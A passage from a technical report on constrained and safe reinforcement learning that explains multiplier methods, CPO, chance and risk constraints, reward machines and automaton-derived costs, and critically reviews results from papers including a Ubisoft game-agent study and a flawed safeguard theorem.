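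Uncertainty about the environment itself is a more worrying exception for open worlds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability could lie anywhere in a range and the policy has to work for every value in that range. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value.

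### Multipliers that swing

Even when the duality gap is zero, knowing the correct multipliers may not be enough to find the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. At the correct multipliers, all policies score the same, including the one that violates a constraint by staying in the first region forever.

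Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multiplier $\lambda$ after training, as the agent acts. The policy takes $\lambda$ as an extra input, which tells it how far behind the agent is on each requirement. In the two-route example, the deployed agent would repeatedly take the short route once and then the safe route twice. They tested the method on a task that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. An alternative is to save the policy from every round and pick one at random for each episode, but this requires storing many neural networks.

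The swings get larger when the policy responds slowly. In the same paper's test of the ordinary method on the smaller problem, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts (short runs of the policy), but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. Until then, the multiplier kept climbing and the larger violations continued.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, take a remedy from industrial control. If $e_k$ is the amount by which the agent is over budget in round $k$, a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative) would set

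$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The ordinary update is roughly the middle term alone, a running total of past harm above the budget. The first term responds to the current excess, and the last responds when harm is rising, even if it is still under budget. Adding these two terms damps swings caused by delay. It can't stop the switching in the two-route example if the agent fully re-optimises for each penalty weight, because no constant weight makes the agent prefer the one-in-three mixture.

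### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It doesn't carry a multiplier over from one round to the next. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the best new policy nearby:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \kappa.$$

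The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward the old policy would collect on average if it took action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as usual, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. The averages use states that the old policy visits and actions that the new one would choose. The last condition limits how much the action probabilities can change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the policies within this limit form the trust region. The learner can estimate all of these quantities from data it already has. At the old policy, the estimates match the true quantities in both value and slope, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, so they are accurate for small policy changes.

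If the current policy is feasible, Achiam and colleagues prove that the next one satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee is real but can be very weak. With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the agent to exceed the budget by 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent that is unsafe at every step has a discounted total of only 100.

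The practical version also relies on approximations, so it can exceed the budget. When no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, it takes a step only to reduce cost. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) compared CPO with an ordinary multiplier method on five simulated robot tasks. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five, though in four of them this was the cost with the margin added. The multiplier method usually ended up within budget but often over- or undercorrected before then. In the wide-circle task, its costs spiked around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier hadn't yet adjusted to the new skill. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in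 the simplest tasks but could substantially reduce reward. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the spike shows a general weakness of the method, since a multiplier that is right for an agent's current skills may be too low once it learns a new one.

Later methods also take small steps but handle the constraint differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves reward, then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the constraint. C-TRPO (Milosevic et al., 2025), as described in *CSPO* (2026), builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies, which makes steps near the limit more cautious. If the policy becomes unsafe anyway, C-TRPO switches to reducing expected harm.

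### What an average budget permits

All these methods limit expected harm, so they can allow rare episodes of heavy harm, as the damage budget did earlier. In the two-route example, the expected harm of 0.3 could come from a scratch with a harm of 0.3 on every trip, or from a 3% chance of falling into lava, with a harm of 10. The CMDP has the same solution in both cases, but with lava the optimal policy destroys the agent in 1% of episodes, and the harm in each of those is 100 times the budget.

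A chance constraint limits how often the total cost $C$ of an episode exceeds some level $b$:

$$P(C > b) \le \delta.$$

With $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.005$, the agent facing lava can take the short route only one time in six and earns 6.67, while the agent facing scratches can take it every time and earns 10. A CMDP can express this constraint with a one-time charge, like the one for breaking the lava rule, at the step where the cost so far first exceeds $b$. The budget is then $\delta$ (without discounting), and the state must include the cost so far.

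Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 5%, so it distinguishes a cost of 10 from a cost of 10,000. A chance constraint treats the two alike because both are above $b$. If the agent takes the short route one time in three, the conditional value at risk is 2 for lava, because a fifth of those worst episodes cost 10 and the others cost nothing. For scratches it is 0.3. *TRC* (2023) combines this measure with trust regions like those in CPO.

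The strictest version requires the total cost to stay within the budget in *every* episode. With a budget of 0.1, that rules out the short route in both cases, and the agent earns 6. There may be no feasible policy, as when an agent has to walk alongside lava in the grid with random moves. If the designer writes the requirement as a chance constraint with $\delta = 0$, the multiplier can only rise, as with any zero budget. A designer who needs certainty will usually have to restrict the available actions as well, for example with a shield.

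A guarantee about long-run averages does not ensure that every episode is safe. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their agent meets its requirements "with probability one", but the requirements concern its average over an unlimited run. An agent that cycles through short, safe, safe forever also has an average cost of 0.1 with probability one, but still falls into the lava about once every hundred trips.

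### Recent comparisons

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) compares constrained learners based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier. The paper's own method, PPO-LTL, also uses multipliers but takes its costs from automata that monitor rules about the order of events. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three random seeds.

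| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Collisions listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 8.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 103.0 |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the strict version's collision rate was 45% lower than plain PPO's. With three seeds and ranges that overlap this much, the difference could be luck. The standard multiplier method improved on PPO by only 0.029. The last column also lists far more collisions for the strict version than for PPO. Zhang and colleagues define a violation rate as violations divided by steps, but PPO's 8 collisions over a listed length of 4,030 steps would give 0.002, not 0.262, so the columns must measure different things. All of the agents also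 drove poorly, and even the best one completed less than a quarter of its route.

In Zhang and colleagues' other environment, where a simulated robot moves between coloured zones, PPO hit walls least often, at 3.7%, compared with 6.0% for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.3% and 4.7% for the two PPO-LTL versions. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward, 23.23 against 17.95 for PPO. Its final multiplier was 0.00, so the cost no longer affected the policy update. Yet they report that this agent seriously violated the rules about event order, with a violation cost of 56.98. A multiplier near zero therefore shows that an agent is within the budget it trained on, but that budget may limit the wrong cost.

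### The Ubisoft study

A budget can also make it easier for designers to specify what they want. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this at Ubisoft, a video game company. Their computer-controlled characters had to reach a goal while, for example, staying out of lava and not running out of energy.

Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties in a small map called Arena. They tested every combination of seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the agent had one requirement, to look at a marker 90% of the time, many of the 7 runs worked. When it also had to stay out of lava 99% of the time, 2 of 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With a third requirement, about energy, none of the 343 runs succeeded.

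In their constrained version, each cost is 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and the learner averages it over time steps. The budget is then the maximum share of time the behaviour may take up. In an example from Ubisoft's account of the work, a 10% limit on jumping lets the character jump when it needs to, and nobody has to work out how many points to deduct for a jump.

Two things went wrong with the standard multiplier method. One was that a multiplier grows without limit if the agent can't meet its constraint. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by ordering an agent never to touch the ground for 7.5 million steps and then giving it a feasible limit. By then, the huge multiplier had destabilised training and performance had collapsed. They fixed this by rescaling the weights on the reward and the constraints so that they always add up to 1:

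$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

The learner adjusts the numbers $z_k$, $a_0$ is a constant, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the reward.

The other problem was that, with five constraints at once, the agent satisfied all of them but failed the task entirely, because nearly any move towards the goal would have broken one. Roy and colleagues therefore added a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used that constraint's weight for the main reward whenever it was larger than $\lambda_0$. The agent then learned to reach the goal and, later, to satisfy all five original constraints.

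The comparison with fixed penalties is slightly uneven. Each agent with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million, and the successful ones also had the extra success constraint. However, the 343 failed runs with fixed penalties used about a billion steps in total.

The larger test used a map called OpenWorld, with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings, lava and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The goal moved to a new random place each episode. The agent had four constraints, including a limit of 0.1% of time steps in lava, and had to reach the goal in at least 80% of episodes. It met all the requirements after up to 50 million steps of training. The multiplier settings in the paper differ between the two maps, although according to Ubisoft's account they needed no changes for the larger one. For example, the learning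 rate for the multipliers was 0.03 in Arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld.

Roy and colleagues chose OpenWorld's hazards in advance, and the agent received a signal indicating whether it was standing in lava. Despite its name, then, OpenWorld is far from an environment whose hazards nobody can list. A limit on time steps in lava is also a weak guarantee, because an agent could touch lava once in every 1,000-step episode and still comply, though that may be fine for a game character. Since Roy and colleagues cared about the final behaviour, their method does not try to keep the agent out of lava while it learns.

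### Penalties set by hand in Minecraft

Minecraft itself is much closer to an open world, and one research project there relied on hand-set rewards. The team started from a model that had learned the game from videos of human players and from further training to make a diamond pickaxe. They then trained it to explore and survive, with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Staying alive | 0.0002 per step |
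| Entering an unexplored 4 × 4 area | 2 |
| Finding a new biome (a type of landscape) | 100 |
| Taking $x$ damage | $-2x$ |
| Dying | −300 |

These numbers fix the trade-off between death and exploration. One death cancels the reward for three new biomes or 150 new areas, so a 10% risk of death is worth taking for anything more than 15 new areas. Probably no one would choose these trade-offs deliberately, and the −300 doesn't indicate how often the finished agent will die. With a constraint such as "die in at most 5% of episodes", the designer would at least be stating the aim directly.

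The team reported that the agent learned to explore new ground and avoid monsters, drowning and falls. They gave only qualitative evidence, without death rates or survival times, so we can't tell whether −300 was too much or too little.

They trained another agent and rewarded it only for collecting items, with 1, 5 or 25 points for each depending on rarity. A dead agent can't collect anything, so the team hoped it would learn to stay alive. It became good at gathering materials but kept dying of hunger or at night.

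A death budget might not have helped the agent. The team explained that the original model had never learned to manage food or build shelters, and the agent didn't discover these skills by chance. If no policy the agent can learn keeps deaths under 5%, the multiplier keeps rising, as it did for Ubisoft's agent that wasn't allowed to touch the ground.

Whether a policy meets a budget on average harm also depends on how many episodes start by day and how many by night. Agents in the project that died at night restarted in daylight and saw too little of the night, so the team started 70% of survival training episodes after dark. Suppose an agent dies in 20% of episodes that start at night and 2% of those that start by day. Its death rate is 14.6% with the team's mix of starting times and 11% with an even split. The same policy would therefore exceed a 12% budget during training but meet it afterwards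 with an even split.

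## Reward machines and rewards that depend on past events

A budget limits the average harm an agent causes, but whether stepping into lava counts as harm can depend on what the agent did earlier. A reward machine tracks that history and sets the reward accordingly. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 and later revised it. They noted that learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, even though somebody had to program it. An agent that can see the program's structure, such as the two stages of a task, can use it to learn faster.

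### The machine for the lava rule

In its simple form, a reward machine is a finite automaton like the one for the lava rule. Its transition function is $\delta(q, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the set of propositions that are true now. It has a reward function $\rho(q, \sigma)$, which gives the reward for each step, and terminal states, which end the episode, instead of accepting states. A machine for an endless task has no terminal states.

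In the general form, each state of the machine outputs a reward function over $(s, a, s')$ instead of a number. The reward can then depend on details that aren't included in the propositions, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

A terminal state may mean that the agent finished the task or broke a rule, and only the rewards distinguish the two. Omi and colleagues retain accepting and rejecting states in their version, which they call a safeguard.

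To turn the lava automaton into a reward machine, we keep its four states and add a prize of 10 on the far side of the lava. We also add a state $q_{\text{done}}$ for an agent that has the prize. Both $q_{\text{done}}$ and $q_{\text{rej}}$ are terminal.

| Current state | What is true now | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q_0$ (no wood yet) | wood | $q_1$ | 0 |
| $q_1$ (has wood) | workbench | $q_2$ | 0 |
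| $q_0$ or $q_1$ | lava | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | −100 |
| $q_0$, $q_1$ or $q_2$ | prize | $q_{\text{done}}$ | 10 |
| $q_0$, $q_1$ or $q_2$ | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

Here is what happens to an agent that runs the errand first and to one that walks straight into the lava:

| Step | Safe trace | State after | Reward | Unsafe trace | State after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
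| 1 | nothing | $q_0$ | 0 | nothing | $q_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | wood | $q_1$ | 0 | lava | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | −100 |
| 3 | nothing | $q_1$ | 0 | – | – | – |
| 4 | workbench | $q_2$ | 0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | lava | $q_2$ | 0 | – | – | – |
| 6 | prize | $q_{\text{done}}$ | 10 | – | – | – |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the returns are about 9.5 and −99. If the reward depended only on position, both agents would get the same reward for stepping onto the lava. The machine also solves the earlier problem with rewarding the agent for collecting wood. If the arrow from $q_0$ to $q_1$ carries a reward of 1, the agent receives it only once, because the machine never returns to $q_0$.

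A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. A machine with more states can distinguish histories by any pattern that a regular expression can describe. A few extra states are enough to penalise the third visit to a cell, but no finite machine can count visits without limit.

### Pairing the machine with the environment

The agent has to know the machine's state as well as its own position, so the learner works on pairs $(s, q)$. The resulting decision problem is the product process. Its transition probabilities are

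$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta\big(q, L(s,a,s')\big) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is Markovian over these pairs because $q$ holds everything the rule needs from earlier in the episode. The current cell and the action determine the probability of each next cell. The labelling function $L$ then maps the step $(s, a, s')$ to the propositions that are true. Those propositions and $q$ determine the reward and the next machine state.

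Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn the task, and it keeps any guarantees it has for MDPs. The problem is larger, however, since combining a grid of 100 cells with the machine's three non-terminal states gives 300 pairs. A program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can update the machine's state as the agent moves.

### Learning from steps the agent didn't take

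To an ordinary tabular algorithm, the shore in $q_0$ and the shore in $q_2$ are unrelated states, so the agent has to learn its way around the map three times. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experience. After each real step, the learner works out what the reward and the next machine state would have been from *every* non-terminal machine state $\bar q$, and it trains on the whole set:

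$$\big\{\big(s, \bar q, a, \rho(\bar q, \sigma), s', \delta(\bar q, \sigma)\big)\ \text{for every } \bar q\big\}, \qquad \sigma = L(s,a,s').$$

When the agent crosses the lava legally in $q_2$, it gets a reward of 0. The learner also records that the same step from $q_0$ or $q_1$ would have earned −100 and ended the episode, so the agent can learn the penalty for a violation without committing one. Toro Icarte and colleagues are more interested in learning speed. Their main example is a robot that has to deliver coffee in an office without stepping on decorations and breaking them. If the robot reaches the office before it has any coffee, it still learns the way there.

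These extra experiences are only accurate if a move has the same physical result in every machine state. If the wood really becomes a bridge, $s$ has to record the bridge, and the extra experiences then describe an agent that has a bridge but hasn't found wood, which never happens. The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from steps its current policy would not produce. CPO can't use the extra experiences because it estimates everything from the current policy's own episodes. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy with Q-learning on a table of values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

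### Subtasks and intermediate rewards

Their hierarchical method trains a separate policy for each useful arrow in the machine, such as finding wood or reaching the workbench, and a higher-level policy chooses which to run next. Each subtask is easier to learn than the whole task, but its policy doesn't account for what comes afterwards. The wood policy heads for the nearest tree even if another tree stands next to the workbench, so the agent can settle permanently on a worse route. In the grid experiments, a policy received a bonus of 1 for triggering its own arrow and no extra penalty for triggering a wrong one, so a coffee-fetching policy that broke a decoration lost only its bonus.

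Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. Each machine state $q$ has a potential $\Phi(q)$, and the learner adds $\gamma\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)$ to the reward for each step from $q$ to $q'$. Toro Icarte and colleagues set $\Phi(q)$ to minus the best return from $q$ for an agent that could trigger any transition at every step. Their reward machine for a coffee delivery task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for breaking a decoration, and both end the episode. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 once it has coffee and 0 when the episode ends.

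With these potentials the robot earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, but the additions add up to the same discounted total on every route. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9, and one that wanders forever without coffee gets $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy because it also earns the original reward.

The bigger problem with the original machine is that it gives a reward of 0 both for breaking a decoration and for never delivering the coffee. A robot that hasn't learned to find the coffee therefore has no reason to avoid breaking decorations.

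### What the structure gains in practice

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with an ordinary learner on the product process. The table gives the average computing time per run. In the first three rows, the agent had to learn all the tasks at once.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual | Hierarchical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office grid | 4 | 60 | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
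| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 60 | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Moving coloured balls | 10 | 20 | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| Simulated cheetah, laps | 1 | 20 | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |

In the office, the counterfactual learner quickly found optimal policies for all four tasks. The hierarchical learner improved faster at first but reached worse policies in the end. The advantage over the ordinary learner was much larger in the Minecraft-like grid, where tasks had up to five stages and rewards were rarer. Shaping helped the ordinary and counterfactual learners on the grids, but it made every method worse when an agent had to learn all ten tasks with the coloured balls.

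The cheetah, a robot with six joints, had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap. The counterfactual learner averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The hierarchical learner managed about 6 because it reached each point at full speed and overshot. The hierarchical learner did better on a second task, a straight run past a series of markers, which it finished in under 90 steps. The counterfactual learner was unreliable on that task and took 120 steps in some runs.

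The comparison counts steps in the environment, which favours methods that do more computing per step. In the Minecraft-like grid, the counterfactual learner took 38 times as long to run as the ordinary one. But giving the ordinary learner more time doesn't always help. In the cheetah lap task, it trained for 30 million steps over more than three days and still did no better than a random policy.

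These results provide little evidence about safety. Every office task included the rule about decorations, but Toro Icarte and colleagues measured average reward, which doesn't distinguish a robot that broke something from one that never finished. The office agents also took a random action 10% of the time during training, regardless of what was on the next cell. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't help with harms the designer forgot to penalise.

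### From strict rules to looser ones

Omi and colleagues use the same kind of machine to reduce violations. If the next state $q'$ is a rejecting state, the safeguard replaces the environment's reward $r_{\mathcal M}$ with a lower one, $r_{\mathcal N}$. The agent can't leave the rejecting states, so it receives $r_{\mathcal N}$ on every remaining step of the episode.

Their method, progressive safeguarded learning, trains an agent on a sequence of safeguards. They compare it to the way parents expose children to risk gradually. In the Minecraft-like grid from the start of this report, the sequence was:

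1. Two basic safeguards: never touch a creeper, and never touch lava.
2. Both remain forbidden after the agent picks up wood.
3. Lava becomes safe once the agent has taken wood to the workbench. This is the lava rule.
4. Creepers become safe once the agent has collected wood and iron and gone to the smithing table, where it could make a sword.

When the agent first reaches a new machine state, it doesn't start from nothing. In the version for small grids, its estimate of the return from an action $a$ is an average over the $k$ preceding machine states:

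$$V(s, q_t, a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Gamma^{\,i-1}\, V(s, q_{t-i}, a).$$

The factor $\Gamma$, which is at most 1, gives less weight to states further back. Suppose the agent values stepping into lava at −10 in both $q_0$ and $q_1$. With $k = 2$ and $\Gamma = 0.9$, its first estimate of that value in $q_2$ is $(-10 - 9)/2 = -9.5$. For neural networks, Omi and colleagues move the new state's parameters part or all of the way towards those of its parent.

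Counterfactual experience gives the learner the correct reward for each machine state, whereas this transfer is only a guess. In $q_2$ the guess is too cautious, since lava is now allowed, but the agent can discover this by occasionally trying the crossing. If a rule instead became stricter during the episode, for example because the bridge burned down, the transfer would make the agent overconfident.

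Omi and colleagues ran the grid experiment 10 times. The progressive agent's return was competitive with an ordinary learner's. The ordinary learner had orders of magnitude more violations than the progressive agent, as did an "intrinsic fear" agent, which receives penalties for states that tend to come shortly before an unsafe one. An agent that trained only on the final safeguard violated it more often than the progressive agent did and never explored the most rewarding parts of the map.

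The ViZDoom test, also with 10 runs, used a first-person shooter where the agent saw only video frames. The agent needed a shield to touch lava safely, and both a shield and a weapon to safely open the door to an enemy. The progressive agent matched the ordinary learner's reward and had the fewest violations of the four methods. Neither test included a learner with a cost budget, so the results don't show whether a sequence of safeguards works better than a multiplier.

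In the third test, Omi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether Python code that opens a network connection is safe to deploy. The model received a reward of 10 for an answer that followed the current rule and −10 otherwise. The first rule accepted any address and port, the second required port 8080, and the third also ruled out an empty address or 0.0.0.0. When GPT-2 trained on the third rule from the start, it did not achieve a meaningful reward.

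This is mainly evidence that easy tasks help a model learn harder ones. Under the first rule the correct answer is always "safe", so GPT-2 could get full marks without reading the code. The rules also became stricter instead of looser, and a mistake led only to a wrong answer, not to a harmful action.

### Does any penalty make the best policy safe?

Omi and colleagues also claim, as a theorem, that if a safe policy exists, then for *any* $r_{\mathcal N} < r_{\mathcal M}$, a policy that maximises expected discounted return also maximises the probability of never breaking the rule. If this were true, a designer would hardly need to think about the size of the penalty.

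A small example contradicts this claim. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent can stay in a safe tunnel that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Or it can take a treasure that gives a reward of 100, after which it must cross forbidden lava. Set $r_{\mathcal N} = 0$, which is below every ordinary reward in the example. The treasure route gives 100 once and then 0 forever, for a return of 100, so the optimal policy takes it and is certain to break the rule.

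This case satisfies all of the paper's assumptions, since a safe policy exists, the rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions. The mistake is in the proof in the appendix, which splits the expected return into the part from safe runs and the part from runs that break the rule. It then replaces the return of every safe run with $r_{\mathcal M}/(1-\gamma)$ and the return of every unsafe run with $r_{\mathcal N}/(1-\gamma)$. This treats the ordinary reward as a constant. It also assumes that an unsafe run earns $r_{\mathcal N}$ from its first step, although it earns ordinary rewards until the violation. With these replacements, the treasure route in the example would have a value of 0 instead of 100.

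The claim does hold if the ordinary reward is the same at every step and some policy is *certain* to stay safe. It can fail with a constant reward if no such policy exists, as on a path beside lava with random moves, because later violations reduce the discounted return less. Suppose the ordinary reward is 1 and $r_{\mathcal N} = 0$. A policy with a 10% chance of breaking the rule on its first step has an expected return of 9. A policy with a 30% chance of breaking it after 20 steps has a higher expected return, about 9.6, although it is three times as likely to break the rule.

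### How large the penalty has to be

In the treasure example, the return for grabbing the treasure is $100 + 9r_{\mathcal N}$, so the safe tunnel is better only if $r_{\mathcal N}$ is below −10. If the violation ends the episode, the agent receives the penalty only once, so the penalty has to exceed 100. The −100 in the lava machine would leave this agent indifferent between the two options.

A general formula comes from Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They consider environments without randomness, where an agent that breaks the rule receives $-C$ on every later step. The best policy is safe if

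$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ bound the ordinary reward and $H$ is the largest number of steps from the point of no return to the violation. A car that is going too fast to stop has passed that point before it hits anyone. With rewards between 1 and 100, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 1$, the formula gives $C > 10$, as in the example. With $H = 10$ it gives $C > 184$, since the agent discounts a penalty that comes later.

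If the ordinary reward is always the same number, the formula reduces to $r_{\mathcal N} < r_{\mathcal M}$, the condition of Omi and colleagues. In practice, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues calculates $C$ from the rewards the agent has seen so far, which can make the penalty too small in an open world. An agent that knows only the tunnel would calculate that any $r_{\mathcal N}$ below 1 is enough, but the penalty is far too small once it finds the treasure. On four simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues' agent achieved competitive rewards with far fewer violations than several other safe learners, but those robots earned reward mainly for moving forward, so the tests did not include a large reward that the agent had yet to discover.

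A penalty can also be too small when an unsafe state ends the episode. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is −1, the best policy is to enter it to avoid further negative rewards. A penalty above 2 for entering the unsafe state makes the goal the better choice. In stochastic environments, the necessary penalty also depends on how much the agent's actions affect where it ends up.

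*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which some finite penalty always enforces safety and larger penalties do not harm optimality. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, but a designer could choose a very large one instead. However, the result concerns the optimal policy, which training may never find, as with the heavily penalised four-legged robot of Achiam and colleagues.

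### Putting the rule ahead of the reward

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a patrol robot whose reward machine gives a reward for each lap of four rooms. A loose electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can try to fix it, with a 1/5 chance of being permanently disabled, or take a longer route that avoids it. Suppose a lap takes 20 steps on the short route and 30 on the longer one, each lap earns a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Ignoring the time for the repair, the expected discounted return is about 3.6 if the robot tries to fix the wire and about 2.8 if it takes the longer route, so it tries to fix the wire.

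To fix this, they mark one of the machine's states as accepting and require the robot to visit it infinitely often. The robot first maximises the probability of meeting this requirement, and uses reward only to choose between policies that do so equally well. Breaking down would end the patrol, so the robot should take the longer route.

Hahn and colleagues train such an agent with ordinary algorithms by turning the requirement back into a reward with a large weight $f$. They prove that a large enough $f$ always exists. In their proof, $f$ is roughly the largest possible difference in return between two policies, divided by the gap in success probability between the best policies and the next best. If the difference is 100, $f$ would be about 500 for a gap of 0.2 and about 100,000 for a gap of 0.001, but nobody knows the gap in an open world. In their experiments, they used weights from 10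 to 500 and could check the learned policies against exact solutions because they had complete models of the environments.

Even with the right weight, a reward machine only makes violations lead to less reward than compliance and does not prevent them. An agent that is still learning, or that sometimes explores at random, can walk into the lava at any time, and the machine enters $q_{\text{rej}}$ only after the agent has done so.

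## Turning a rule about event order into a constraint

A reward machine combines the task and the rule in one reward, so its designer has to find a penalty that outweighs anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. Alternatively, the reward can cover only the task, and the automaton can be used to calculate a separate cost with its own budget in a CMDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) points out that the cost in a standard CMDP depends only on the current state and action. A rule about event order therefore needs the product process again.

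*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of turning rules about event order into constraints. The researchers wrote each constraint as a finite automaton and added the automaton's state to the environment's state. They also used the automaton's state to learn a dense cost, which gives the agent feedback at many steps instead of only when it breaks the rule.

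### From the formula to the cost

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, read the safety conditions directly off the automaton. With a cost added at the end, the procedure has four steps:

1. Translate the LTL formula into an automaton. A software library called Spot does this automatically.
2. Find the dead ends, which are the automaton states from which no path leads to an accepting state. These are the rejecting states.
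3. For every other state $q$, list the events that would move the automaton from $q$ into a dead end. The safety condition $S(q)$ is that none of them happens.
4. While the agent acts, check $S(q)$ at every step and charge a cost when it fails.

The lava rule has one dead end, $q_{\text{rej}}$, and the procedure gives these conditions:

| Automaton state | Event that leads to $q_{\text{rej}}$ | Safety condition $S(q)$ | Cost of stepping on lava | Event that makes progress |
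| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $q_0$: no wood yet | lava | no lava | 1 | wood |
| $q_1$: has wood | lava | no lava | 1 | workbench |
| $q_2$: wood taken to workbench | none | no restriction | 0 | – |

The cost is therefore $c = \mathbb{1}(\text{lava and } q \in \{q_0, q_1\})$, the same one-time cost as in the earlier formula for this rule.

The last column comes from the arrows left after step 3. It contains the liveness part of the formula, which Manganaris and colleagues use to give the agent its goals. Separating the safety and liveness parts also limits the effect of a badly written formula. The first attempt at the lava rule wrongly required the agent to finish the errand, but it produces the same safety conditions as the correct version. The two versions differ only in whether $q_0$ and $q_1$ are accepting, and neither state is a dead end in either version.

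However, the search for dead ends uses only the automaton, not the map. If the only tree burns down, the agent can never finish the errand, but the automaton still has a path from $q_0$ to $q_2$.

### The worst moment instead of the total

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, or ACQL, uses these conditions to train two separate neural networks. One estimates the value $Q^r$, the future reward after an action, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other estimates $Q^c$, which measures future safety. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest $Q^r$ among those that the safety network considers acceptable:

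$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,Q^c(s,a) > \ell} Q^r(s,a).$$

Here $s$ includes the automaton state and the current goals, and $\ell$ is a safety limit. If no action is acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest $Q^c$.

The safety network doesn't add up costs. It works with a signed number $g$ that is positive while $S(q)$ holds and negative when it fails, such as the distance to the edge of the lava. (The detector therefore has to measure how close the agent is to a violation, and a yes-or-no answer carries less information.) $Q^c$ is the expected value of the *lowest* $g$ from now on:

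$$Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t \ge 0}\, g_t\Big].$$

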